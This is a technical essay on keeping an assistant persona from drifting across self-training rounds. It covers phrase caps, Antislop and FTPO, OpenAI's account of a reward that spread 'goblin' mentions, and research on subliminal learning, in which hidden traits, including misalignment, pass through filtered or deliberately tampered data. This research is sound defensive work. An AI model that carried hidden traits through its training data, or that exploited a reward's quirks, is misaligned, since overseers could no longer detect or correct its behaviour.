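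*OpenCharacter* indirectly supports that assumption. Wang and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of characters, each described in the system prompt, then asked it to play new ones. Its score for matching a character's speaking style rose from 4.05 to 4.27 out of 5, so the many styles in its training data hadn't merged into one. But the model could take the style from the system prompt, and with a grieving user it may have only hints about which style to use.

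In every round, the developer should therefore score the model separately on two sets of new requests, one that invites the trait and one where the trait would be out of place. If jokes hold steady in the first set but become more common in the second, the trait is spreading to requests where it doesn't belong, even if its overall average has barely changed.

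## Finding and limiting repeated phrasing

Some stock phrases will still reach the training data even if a developer varies the requests and the source models. Before each round, the developer can remove exact duplicates, find near-duplicates, compare phrase and sentence-pattern counts with a human baseline, and then cap the overused ones. Lambert lists removing common phrases such as "Certainly" as a character training practice, but notes that the public literature has barely explored this kind of work. Most of the studies below examine fiction written by ordinary models, and none follows a persona through several rounds of training.

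### Removing copies and near-copies

A program can remove exact duplicates by computing a hash of each transcript and keeping one transcript per hash. A hash is a short code that in practice matches only if the text matches. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, includes both answers in the hash of a DPO pair, so it keeps two pairs that share only a prompt.

Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on cleaning multilingual web text, breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five characters. The similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either. Checking every pair among 12,000 transcripts would take 72 million comparisons, so MinHash summarises each document in 112 numbers, divided into blocks of eight, and compares two documents only if all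 eight numbers match in at least one block. Two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have about a 92% chance of being compared, and two with a similarity of 0.3 have about a 0.1% chance. The program then keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates.

Embeddings can also find answers that make the same points in different words. *CuratorKIT* saves its index of embeddings between runs, so an answer from round two of a training loop can't reappear in round five.

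A program that compares whole answers won't catch a phrase that appears once in each of thousands of different answers. Suppose the cooking assistant calls both a risotto and a lentil soup "a hug in a bowl". A 1,000-character answer contains 996 five-character sequences, and the phrase supplies 11 of them. If the two answers share nothing else, their similarity is about 0.6%, far below the usual threshold of 80%. Shared ordinary words would raise the figure, but the answers are different, and the program is right to keep both. Finding the repetition requires counting the phrase across the whole dataset.

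*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a further step that removes long passages repeated across documents. This step would remove a sign-off that the assistant repeats word for word. But a filter sensitive enough to delete "a hug in a bowl" would also delete "a tablespoon of olive oil", which a cooking assistant needs.

### Counting against a human baseline

To find phrases a model overuses, the developer divides each phrase's rate in the model's text by its rate in comparable human text. Raw counts can mislead because some phrases are also common in human writing. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that "once upon a time" appears in 59% of the stories in TinyStories, but children's stories often begin that way. "Took a deep breath" may be a stronger sign of overuse, even though it appears in only 7.5% of the stories in a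 newer collection.

The human text must have a similar purpose to the model's. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an encyclopedia article and a support conversation follow different norms. For the cooking assistant, replies on a cookery forum would be a better baseline than recipe books. The paper also recommends reporting answer length alongside the counts, and finding candidate phrases in one sample but testing them in another, because otherwise some phrases will make the list by chance.

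Paech, Roush and colleagues automated this comparison in *Antislop* (2025). They had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction, removed very common words such as "the", and compared the frequencies of single words, pairs and triples with those in human writing from Reddit and Project Gutenberg. A model's profile consisted of its 120 most overused words and 40 most overused pairs and triples. Each had to appear in answers to at least three prompts, to exclude items such as a character's name repeated in one long story.

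Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people did, and the word triple "heart hammered ribs" about 1,200 times as often. Ratios can be this high just because people hardly ever use the phrase. Even at 1,000 times the human rate, a phrase may be too rare for any user to notice, so the developer should also check how many answers contain it.

Some tics repeat a sentence structure with different words. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) replaces each word with its part of speech and counts the resulting patterns. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same pattern, although the only word they share is "a". *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) applied the method to model-written prose and found that 15 of the 50 most common patterns in that prose were less frequent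 in the human originals. Finding a known template such as "It's not X, it's Y" takes only a search pattern with gaps for the changing words.

### Setting the cap

In an invented example, the phrase "a hug in a bowl" occurs in 480 of 12,000 transcripts (4%) and in 0.05% of comparable human answers, so the assistant uses it 80 times as often as people do. The developer caps the phrase at five times the human rate, which is 0.25%, or 30 transcripts, so the other 450 have to change.

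The human sample must be large enough to measure such a low rate. At 0.05%, a sample of 2,000 human answers has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no examples, while a sample of 20,000 would contain about ten.

Setting the multiple at five is a matter of judgement. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested several ways to stop models from reusing names, but left matching a cap to human habits for future work.

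A phrase that is rare in the training data can still be common in the model's output. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse". In the post-training data of one of the models, OLMo 3, they found these words in only 3,053 of 78,958 stories (3.9%). The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the models were given bare requests such as "Write a story", whereas many of the training stories were fan fiction with established characters. Even so, after training on capped data, the developer should count the phrase in the new model's answers to open-ended requests.

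The words Hamilton and Mimno searched for appeared in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning and 8.0% of the preferred stories for DPO. In DPO data, the developer should count a phrase separately in the chosen and rejected answers, because if 30 chosen answers contain it and no rejected ones do, those 30 pairs train the model to prefer it.

The developer should also apply the cap in every round, after any judge has selected the answers. If the selection factor is 1.5, new data replaces old data, and there is no human text, a phrase that the developer cut to 0.25% only once would return to 4% in about seven rounds.

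### Dropping, regenerating or editing

Dropping the 450 transcripts is the simplest option, and it removes only 3.75% of the data. But the sentences that contain tics often express traits too. Suppose 60% of the transcripts are warm, including all 450. Dropping them lowers the warm share only slightly, to 58%, but doing the same for ten such phrases, each in different transcripts, lowers it to 36%. Dropping transcripts also removes the requests in them, so the assistant may end up with few examples about soup.

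Regenerating the answers keeps the requests in the training data, but requests that produced the phrase once may produce it again. If 30% do, about 135 of the 450 new answers will contain it, and the developer will need several attempts to replace them all. Keeping only the answers without the phrase may also favour less warm answers, so the developer should score the replacements for warmth before accepting them.

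Editing the sentence changes the least, because the request and the rest of the answer stay the same. At two minutes per transcript, a person could edit all 450 in 15 hours. A model would be faster but would add its own habits of phrasing. In a long conversation, the editor also has to check whether a later turn refers back to the phrase. The edit also produces a useful pair for DPO, with the original as the rejected answer and the edited version as the chosen one. Because the two differ only in the phrase, the model has little else to learn from them.

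Editing is usually worth the effort when there are only a few tics. It makes more sense to regenerate answers that are weak in other ways, and to drop those that duplicate many others.

### Suppressing phrases with Antislop

Paech and colleagues also built two tools that stop a model from writing the phrases. One works during generation and the other changes the model's weights.

The Antislop sampler checks the text for banned words, phrases and patterns as the model writes. When it finds one, it goes back to the first token of the match, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the ban strength from 0 to 1, and draws again from the tokens that are still reasonably likely. At a strength of 0.2, the sampler divides the probability by 100.

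A ban below full strength still allows a word when no other word fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next best word, "mural", 0.0005. The penalty lowers the probability of "tapestry" to 0.0099, but the word is still about 20 times as likely as "mural", so the essay can name its subject. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned patterns from ordinary stories but allowed them when a prompt asked for them.

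At full strength, the sampler removed all the banned patterns from Gemma 3 12B's stories, and the quality rating rose slightly. But throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so generation took about 3 and 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, and a list of 30 phrases should slow generation much less.

The sampler keeps no count across transcripts, so it can't enforce a cap. The developer can get the same result by switching the ban off at random for one transcript in 16, which would reduce a phrase from 4% to about 0.25%.

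Final token preference optimization (FTPO) trains the model itself to avoid banned phrases. Each training example is an unfinished answer that stops just before a banned phrase. The phrase's first token is the rejected continuation, and several plausible alternatives are the chosen ones. The sampler produces these examples whenever it backtracks.

FTPO works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. If Δ is a chosen token's logit minus the rejected token's, the loss for that token is

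log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

where m is the margin by which the chosen token should win. A weight multiplies this loss, and it shrinks to zero as Δ approaches m. With a margin of 2, a chosen token that trails the rejected one gets the full push, one that leads by 1 gets half weight, and one that leads by 2 gets none. Two further terms penalise changes to the logits. One holds all the other tokens close to their original values, and a looser one lets the chosen and rejected tokens move a little before any penalty applies.

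DPO has no such stopping point. Its loss keeps falling as the chosen and rejected answers move apart, so training can continue to separate them long after the model has stopped using the phrase. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with both methods to suppress the same patterns and had language models rate the writing.

| | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality, short pieces | Writing quality, long stories |
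|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

DPO also reduced lexical diversity by up to a quarter. FTPO's stopping point seems to matter a great deal, because writing quality fell below 20 when the researchers effectively removed it.

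The table's comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, which was run with a β of 0.1. With β at 1 and a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO lost less than 1% in quality while removing 75% of the patterns, compared with 94% for FTPO. FTPO's results also varied by model. It removed 89% of the patterns from Mistral Small but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B, where the researchers trained just the output layer to avoid damaging the model.

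A loop that restarts from the original model each round discards FTPO's changes to the weights. The developer can still use the FTPO-trained model to write the data, or repeat FTPO at the end.

### When one tic replaces another

A model that can't use a phrase it overuses will use something else, and the replacement can become overused too. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured this with character names in stories by 20 models. They calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories would share a name, then separated names that were common before any intervention from those that became common afterwards.

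When each model was given a list of its 20 most common names to avoid, the old names' contribution to repetition fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while the new names' contribution rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. By these figures, total repetition fell by about three-quarters, although the paper describes banlists as merely displacing the problem. Gemma 3 27B, for example, stopped calling characters Tiber but called 44 of them Hemlock. The replacement names were also odder. In English, the share of characters with a name found in official records fell from 52% to 20%. The repetition averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely named characters without the list. Its repetition got worse because the list prompted it to name more characters, and it called 78 of them Zorvath.

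The same study includes the closest thing to an outside test of FTPO. An FTPO-trained version of Gemma 3 27B had about half the name repetition of the original (4.4% against 9.1%), although Tiber was still its most common name and new names had become more common. Its use of the most overused English sentence openings also fell by half, but its use of the Spanish ones didn't change. These results support the claim that FTPO reduces repetition, but the study didn't repeat the comparison with DPO.

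Mozo Quesada and colleagues' own method counts how often each name has been used. The model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names, and a program rejects any set containing a name that at least 2% of characters already have. This cut repetition by 95% and used 3.3 times as many tokens. Most of the benefit came from asking for several sets, which cut repetition by 89% even without the count. Replacing a phrase is harder than replacing a name because the rest of the sentence may have to change, and the researchers haven't tested the method on phrases.

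The cooking assistant might replace "a hug in a bowl" with "a cuddle in a cup". The count of the original phrase would then fall to zero even though the habit remained. The developer should therefore repeat the whole comparison with human text after each round, not just count the phrases already on the list. Close variants can share one cap, so that no more than 30 transcripts contain either phrase.

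Antislop's software can recount this way and add new patterns to the list. But the settings that Paech and colleagues published for 2,000 patterns allow no automatic additions after the first count, so a developer who copies them should raise the limits on additions.

Telling models to avoid clichéd names didn't help in Mozo Quesada and colleagues' tests, and repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the "not X but Y" habit, suggests correcting the preference data instead, because people who rate answers may be rewarding emphatic phrasing. If a judge favours a whole style, it will favour each replacement phrase in that style as much as the last.

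### Whether the trait weakens too

None of these experiments measured a persona trait before and after removing phrases, so they show only that the wording changed. Research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't mention it, suggests that a trait can remain after its usual wording is removed.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. They discarded paraphrases that mentioned the animal or changed the meaning, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. When the animal was a dolphin, the copy chose it as its favourite 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases did. The increase was 11 points for eagles and two or three for elephants and wolves, and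 there was no clear effect for owls. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences also passed through filtered data in all eight of its new tasks.

A favourite animal is much simpler than warmth or flattery, but these experiments share an important feature with a self-training loop: the same model wrote the data and learned from it. Deleting "great question" is unlikely to reduce flattery, just as OpenAI's removal of creature words from its training data addressed a verbal tic rather than a trait. A modest cap on "a hug in a bowl" may also leave the assistant's warmth intact, as long as the repairs don't remove the warmest answers.

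### Giving signature phrases their own cap

Capping repeated phrases can make an assistant's voice less recognisable, because recurring phrases are part of that voice. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified which of five assistants had written a text with 97.1% accuracy, mostly from patterns in word choice. Some of these patterns survived when another model rewrote or translated the text, so a few caps are unlikely to make an assistant's writing unidentifiable.

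Much of a voice also lies in features too common for such a cap to affect, such as contractions. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave six models the same prompts and found that contractions ranged from about 1,200 to over 30,000 per million words. But comparing a model's text with human text will reveal a catchphrase, because other people don't use it.

The developer should therefore list the intended phrases before counting anything. Each entry needs the phrase and its close variants, the situations it suits, a target rate and a cap. This invented list is for the cooking assistant:

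| Phrase | When to use it | Target | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Taste as you go" | Advice on seasoning | 2% of answers | 3% |
| "We can rescue this" | A dish has gone wrong, but never when the food may be unsafe | 4% | 6% |
| "A hug in a bowl" | Not intended | None | Five times the human rate |

The developer sets the target based on the character they want, so the human rate doesn't matter for the first two phrases. Antislop has a whitelist that keeps chosen phrases off its banlist, but it sets no upper limit, so a judge could still push "taste as you go" into half the answers. When a signature phrase exceeds its cap, the developer should trim it back to the target, because trimming only to the cap would let its rate stay there.

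A phrase can have an acceptable overall rate and still appear where it doesn't belong. If "we can rescue this" stays at 4% but starts appearing in answers about undercooked chicken, the developer needs to fix those answers. A limit of one use per conversation is also sensible, because a phrase that is rare across the dataset can still feel repetitive to a user who hears it four times in ten minutes.

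## Filtering and rewriting style before training

A cap limits one phrase at a time, so an assistant can stay under every cap while its answers as a whole become more gushing or whimsical. To control style more broadly, a developer can filter or rewrite the data before the next model trains on it. A feature filter rejects every example that contains an item on a list, such as the word "goblin". A trait filter rejects examples that a classifier scores as too strong in a trait, whatever words they use. Rewriting keeps the examples and their content but makes the prose plainer.

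No published experiment seems to have followed a persona trait through several rounds of training with and without any of these methods. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's account of a verbal tic, a series of experiments on hidden preferences for animals, and studies of how a model's edits change people's prose.

### Steps and thresholds

The main choice in designing a feature filter is how broadly to match. Suppose the developer of the cooking assistant wants to remove "kitchen magic" and searches for "magic" to catch variants. The search matches 600 of 12,000 transcripts. A person reads 100 of the matches and finds that 35 are fine, because the user had asked about magic custard cake or a magician's birthday party. The filter would discard about 210 good transcripts, most of them about baking and parties. For this reason, Wu and colleagues recommend measuring both how often a pattern occurs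 and how often a reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. The developer should decide in advance how many wrong matches to accept, perhaps five in 100, and narrow the search until a fresh sample meets that limit.

A trait filter scores each example and removes those above a ceiling. The score can come from a language model that rates each answer from 0 to 100, or from a persona vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) say this kind of screening takes less computation than estimating each example's influence on training, though it doesn't model that influence directly.

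The developer should set the ceiling from the seed model's scores and keep it fixed. If the seed model's answers average 60 for warmth with a standard deviation of 12, a ceiling of 80 rejects about 5% of them. If a later batch averages 66, the same ceiling rejects about 12%, and the increase is a sign of drift. Dropping the warmest 5% of each batch would not reveal this drift, because the ceiling would rise to 86 and the rejection rate would stay the same. A small scoring error can change whether an answer near the ceiling is kept, so it is worth scoring those answers twice and having a person read some of them.

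Rewriting needs a prompt, a check that the new text preserves the content, and limits on its trait score. *LITERARYBIGFIVE* (2026), a paper on imitating authors' styles, also includes a prompt for removing them, with instructions to keep the meaning, tense and sentence order, add and remove nothing, and avoid emotional, figurative or decorative language. The instructions on preserving the text suit character training, but the ban on emotional, figurative or decorative language would remove much of a warm or poetic persona, so the developer should replace it with a list of the particular habits to remove.

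For the content test, the developer could borrow a threshold from Gisler and colleagues, who had GPT-4o-mini rate each paraphrase's fidelity from 0 to 1 and kept only those above 0.95. When a second model rechecked the accepted paraphrases of neutral sentences, it rejected only about 2%. The developer should then score the rewritten answers for the trait and reject any that are below a floor or still above the ceiling.

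Rewriting the chosen answers in DPO pairs into a plain style needs extra care. The rejected answers are often plain already, so the chosen answers would then differ from them mainly in the rewriting model's habits, and training would reinforce those habits.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

The best-documented case of a feature filter is in OpenAI's April 2026 account. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. While OpenAI was checking for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked it to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

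The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its system prompt called for playful language and warned against taking weighty subjects too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

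The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning, in which a reward scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI designed one reward to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

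OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same relative proportion in answers without the prompt. Reuse of the model's output may then have spread the habit further. According to OpenAI, the reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned them more often, and some of its answers became data for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with other overused creatures: raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

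OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed its tendency to mention goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the mentions.

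### Auditing the reward

OpenAI's comparison is a good template for finding a reward that favours a tic. The developer collects many answers to each prompt, divides them into those with the tic and those without, and compares the two groups' average rewards. Comparing answers to the same prompt prevents differences between topics from distorting the result. If training uses several rewards, each needs its own comparison.

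The 76.2% figure measures how consistently the reward favoured creature words, but not how strongly. A reward with no preference would score them higher in about half the datasets by chance. To predict how fast a tic will grow, a developer also needs the selection factor, which OpenAI didn't publish.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the word or the playful style around it raised the reward. To find out, the developer can replace "little formatting goblins" with "small formatting errors", leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again. The reward will fall if the phrase was raising it, but if it hardly changes, the style was responsible and filtering out the word "goblin" won't be enough.

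A judge model may have preferences that a word search can't find. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a judge model a favourite animal and trained a second model on the judge's scores. It paired each run with another that used the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a different favourite. The pairing was necessary because the changes common to both runs varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect of the animal. A developer who corrects a reward can likewise train one copy of the model with the old reward and one with the new, then compare the two copies with each other instead of with the original model.

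Binary choices, like those used to build DPO pairs, carry less information than scores. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tested such choices with one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge and another as the student. Weckbecker and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that even binary labels can pass on a preference. Filtering the text of the answers can't remove a preference conveyed by the judge's choice between them.

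### What the goblin filter achieved

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the filter helped. Retiring the personality, removing the reward, filtering the data and adding the instruction would each reduce the number of goblins users saw, so a fall after all four could be due to any of them.

OpenAI attributes a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins to retiring the Nerdy personality. It doesn't single out the effect of any other change, including the filter. The attribution fits the earlier figures, which imply that mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds if everyone using Nerdy had switched to another personality and nothing else had changed. But GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered Nerdy with it.

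ChatGPT was still mentioning goblins in May, when TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) printed examples from a long conversation about a presentation, including "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so these examples aren't evidence against the filter. A model trained on filtered data from the start would be a better test, but Wu and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence up to October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models. For two of the GPT-6 models, OpenAI had published side-by-side examples of improved phrasing but no general rate of tics. No count of goblins in those models seems to be public.

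To measure what a filter contributes, a developer should train four copies of the same model, one with the corrected reward, one with filtered data, one with both and one with neither. The developer should test all four on the same prompts, without an instruction that suppresses the tic. If only the filter were tested, the uncorrected reward could bring the tic back after fine-tuning and make the filter look useless, even if it would work well with a corrected reward.

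*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows why it is worth testing the effect of filtering separately from the effect of added data. The study added text about well-behaved AI to a model's pretraining data, both with and without filtering out other discussion of AI. Filtering gave the pretrained model only a small extra benefit, most of which disappeared after post-training. The researchers concluded that this gain didn't justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful data. Without the unfiltered version, they could have mistaken the effect of the added text for an effect of filtering. The study used pretraining text about AI, however, rather than text with a persona.

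### Traits that pass through filtered text

The main objection to filtering is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in July 2025. According to Gisler and colleagues, Cloud's team told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered the output and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on it. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

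Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any text the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* summarises this theorem.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how numbers could do this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and this shift slightly changes every choice the model makes, including which number comes next. A student with the same internals can best match those choices by learning a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. A model from another family represents owls differently, so the same numbers don't produce the same shift. When the researchers undid the learned shift in a student, more than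 half of the trait disappeared.

The same study provides the closest evidence on speaking style. Blank and colleagues pushed a teacher's internal activity towards several styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and concise ones, and trained students on the number sequences it produced. Styles that showed strongly in the teacher's ordinary answers could pass to the student, but baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which appeared in fewer than 20% of those answers, did not.

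The theorem describes movement towards the teacher, not beyond it, so in a self-training loop subliminal learning could weaken a filter without itself making a trait grow. If an assistant's warmth score has drifted from 60 to 66 and its developer filters the data back to an average of 60, the next model might still score above 60. Scoring the filtered data can't detect this, so the developer has to score the trained model.

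The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of all of them. A preference for cats transferred best when the add-on's size, or rank, was 8, and one for eagles when it was 64. Blank and colleagues likewise saw no transfer in any of three models when they trained all the weights. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't publish, so it's unclear whether their results also depend on LoRA.

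The system prompt also made a large difference. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. A student was then trained, with Qwen's usual system prompt, on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% with no prompt. An assistant that trains and runs with the same system prompt is therefore more exposed to this effect.

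A developer can avoid most of the risk by training all the weights or by using a teacher with a different base model. Open Character Training uses such a teacher in its distillation stage, but not when the student writes its own reflections. If neither option is practical, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

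### Finding the responsible examples

A more precise filter might find the examples that carry a hidden trait. Weckbecker and colleagues estimated how much each training example contributed to a model's preference for an animal, then removed between 10% and 90% of the data, starting with either the most or the least influential examples. They tested three models with three animals each.

Removing the most influential examples worked well for dogs on Qwen 2.5 3B, lowering the preference below the original model's. It worked less well for elephants on that model, and on OLMo 3 7B, ranking whole examples was almost useless except for dogs. Ignoring individual tokens during training usually worked better than dropping whole examples, probably because the signal lies in a few tokens scattered across many examples, which a filter on entire transcripts is poorly suited to remove.

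Other defences change the training instead of the data. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalised a model for moving away from its original predictions, strongly in the first pass through the data and progressively less after that. They trained five models on maths solutions written by teacher models with favourite animals. The penalty cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 to 0.85 percentage points, while maths accuracy still rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. It also kept a student model from picking up a teacher's habit of answering in French.

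*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. The researchers fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for the weight change that is most consistent across the runs. They can then exaggerate that change to see what the trait is, or remove it. In their tests, removing the change suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss of skill.

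Neither defence suits character training without modification. Penalising departures from the original model's predictions would work against the intended warmth as well as any unwanted trait. The other defence targets the most consistent change across the model's writing, which is likely to be its character.

### Whether paraphrasing removes the hidden signal

Paraphrasing replaces the exact words that might carry a hidden signal, but it doesn't stop a trait from passing to the student when the paraphrasing model has that trait, as in the experiment by Gisler and colleagues described earlier. The student picked up the preference even when the sentences attacked the teacher's favourite animal. After a model that preferred dolphins faithfully paraphrased lines calling them vicious bullies, the student trained on those paraphrases still chose dolphins 18 points more often than a student of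 a neutral paraphraser. This effect was about the same as with unrelated sentences. For eagles, the hostile sentences had slightly more effect than the unrelated ones.

Yanagisawa and colleagues compared paraphrasing with their penalty and found that, in many of their set-ups, the preference still passed to the student after paraphrasing. But they paraphrased only the prompts, not the teacher's answers, which are the text the student learned to write. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study of deliberately tampered data, reports that a trait still passed on after another model had paraphrased every example.

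If Blank and colleagues are right that the signal depends on a model's particular internals, having a model from another family rewrite the answers should weaken it, but the tampering result is a reason not to rely on that. A direct test would have an unrelated model rewrite a warm assistant's answers on neutral subjects, then compare the warmth of students trained on the originals with that of students trained on the rewrites. No one seems to have run this test, or any other test of style normalization on a persona trait.

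### A rewriting model adds its own habits

*PEER* (2025), a paper on emotional support conversations, reports that training on dialogues simply rewritten by a model did not improve the trained model's accuracy. The rewritten dialogues had often converged on a single style, which the researchers thought reflected the rewriting model's own personality. To fix this, they drew a different personality for each dialogue, had GPT-4o rewrite the dialogue to match, and discarded results that were inconsistent or sounded artificial.

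Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which model rewriting also made human writing less varied, reducing the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. They cite another study in which models changed writers' intended meaning even when asked only to correct grammar, which is a good reason to keep the content test strict.

Asking the model to preserve the writer's voice helps only partly. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured 13 features of style in personal narratives before and after three models rewrote them. The features moved by an average of 1.11 standard deviations when the prompt was a general request to improve the text, and by 1.16 when it was only a request to rewrite it. Telling the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average shift to 0.76, but 85% of the features still moved in the same direction as without that instruction.

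The more transcripts a model rewrites, the more often it introduces its own verbal tics into the dataset. Suppose the rewriting model writes "rest assured" in 8% of its output. The phrase will appear in about 960 transcripts if the model rewrites all 12,000, but in only about 48, or 0.4% of the dataset, if it rewrites 600. The developer should also avoid using the latest model in the loop as the rewriter, because any habit it had acquired would enter the data through both the original answers and the rewrites.

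*RT-SFT* (2026), a paper on changing the style of text, argues that a model prompted to rewrite text unavoidably adds its own style and biases. The paper's method instead translates each sentence into another language and back. This is a good way to produce plain text, but it can't selectively remove tics and keep wanted traits. A literal phrase like "kitchen magic" might even survive translation into German and back while the humour around it is lost.

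### Trimming the strongest examples or normalizing everything

In character training, an answer's style is much of what the developer wants to teach. Normalizing the style of every answer removes the character along with the tics, and the next model then learns the rewriter's style instead. Normalizing makes sense mainly for data that isn't meant to teach character, such as maths solutions or summaries that the assistant wrote in its usual chatty voice.

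Trimming is gentler, but it has a drawback that an average score doesn't show. The table continues the example of a batch whose average warmth score has drifted from 60 to 66, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. In the last row, the developer divides the scores into four bands, with boundaries at 48, 60 and 72, and randomly discards answers until each band holds the same share of answers as it did for the seed model.

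| Treatment | Answers dropped | Average warmth | Answers above 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model, for comparison | – | 60 | 16% |
| New batch, untreated | 0% | 66 | 31% |
| Drop everything above 80 | 12% | 63 | 21% |
| Drop everything above 72 | 31% | 60 | 0% |
| Thin all four bands | 58% | 61 | 16% |

A ceiling of 80 corrects only half the drift. A ceiling of 72 corrects all of it but removes all the warmest answers, which made up 16% of what the seed model wrote. An assistant trained on the result would have the right average warmth but would never be very warm, even with someone who was upset. Thinning the bands keeps the seed model's range and nearly restores its average, but the developer must generate about 2.4 times as many answers to end up with the same number.

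Many of the warmest answers probably went to people who were upset, where warmth is appropriate, so filtering out all of the warmest answers would be a mistake. OpenAI avoided a similar mistake with creature words. It found that most of the model's uses of "frog" were legitimate, and a filter that matched every creature would have removed answers about actual frogs. The developer can limit the damage by setting a separate warmth ceiling for each kind of request, based on how warmly the seed model answered such requests.

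When an answer above the ceiling has content worth keeping, rewriting it towards the seed model's usual warmth is better than dropping it, because the request stays in the dataset. However, rewriting every answer above a ceiling of 72 would spread the rewriting model's habits to 31% of the example batch, compared with 12% for a ceiling of 80. It is therefore sensible to start by correcting the judge or reward that caused the drift, thinning the overfull bands, and rewriting only the few extreme answers whose content is hard to replace.

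## Checking that the intended character survives

Suppose "kitchen magic" almost disappears from the cooking assistant's answers. The cap may have worked, or the assistant may have become too bland to write anything of the kind, and a phrase count looks the same either way. To tell a successful control from one that has merely weakened the persona, the developer compares the new model with the seed model in three ways:

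- The intended trait still appears, at about its old strength, on topics and in formats that the training data didn't cover.
- The trait withstands attempts to break it, such as an instruction to drop the act.
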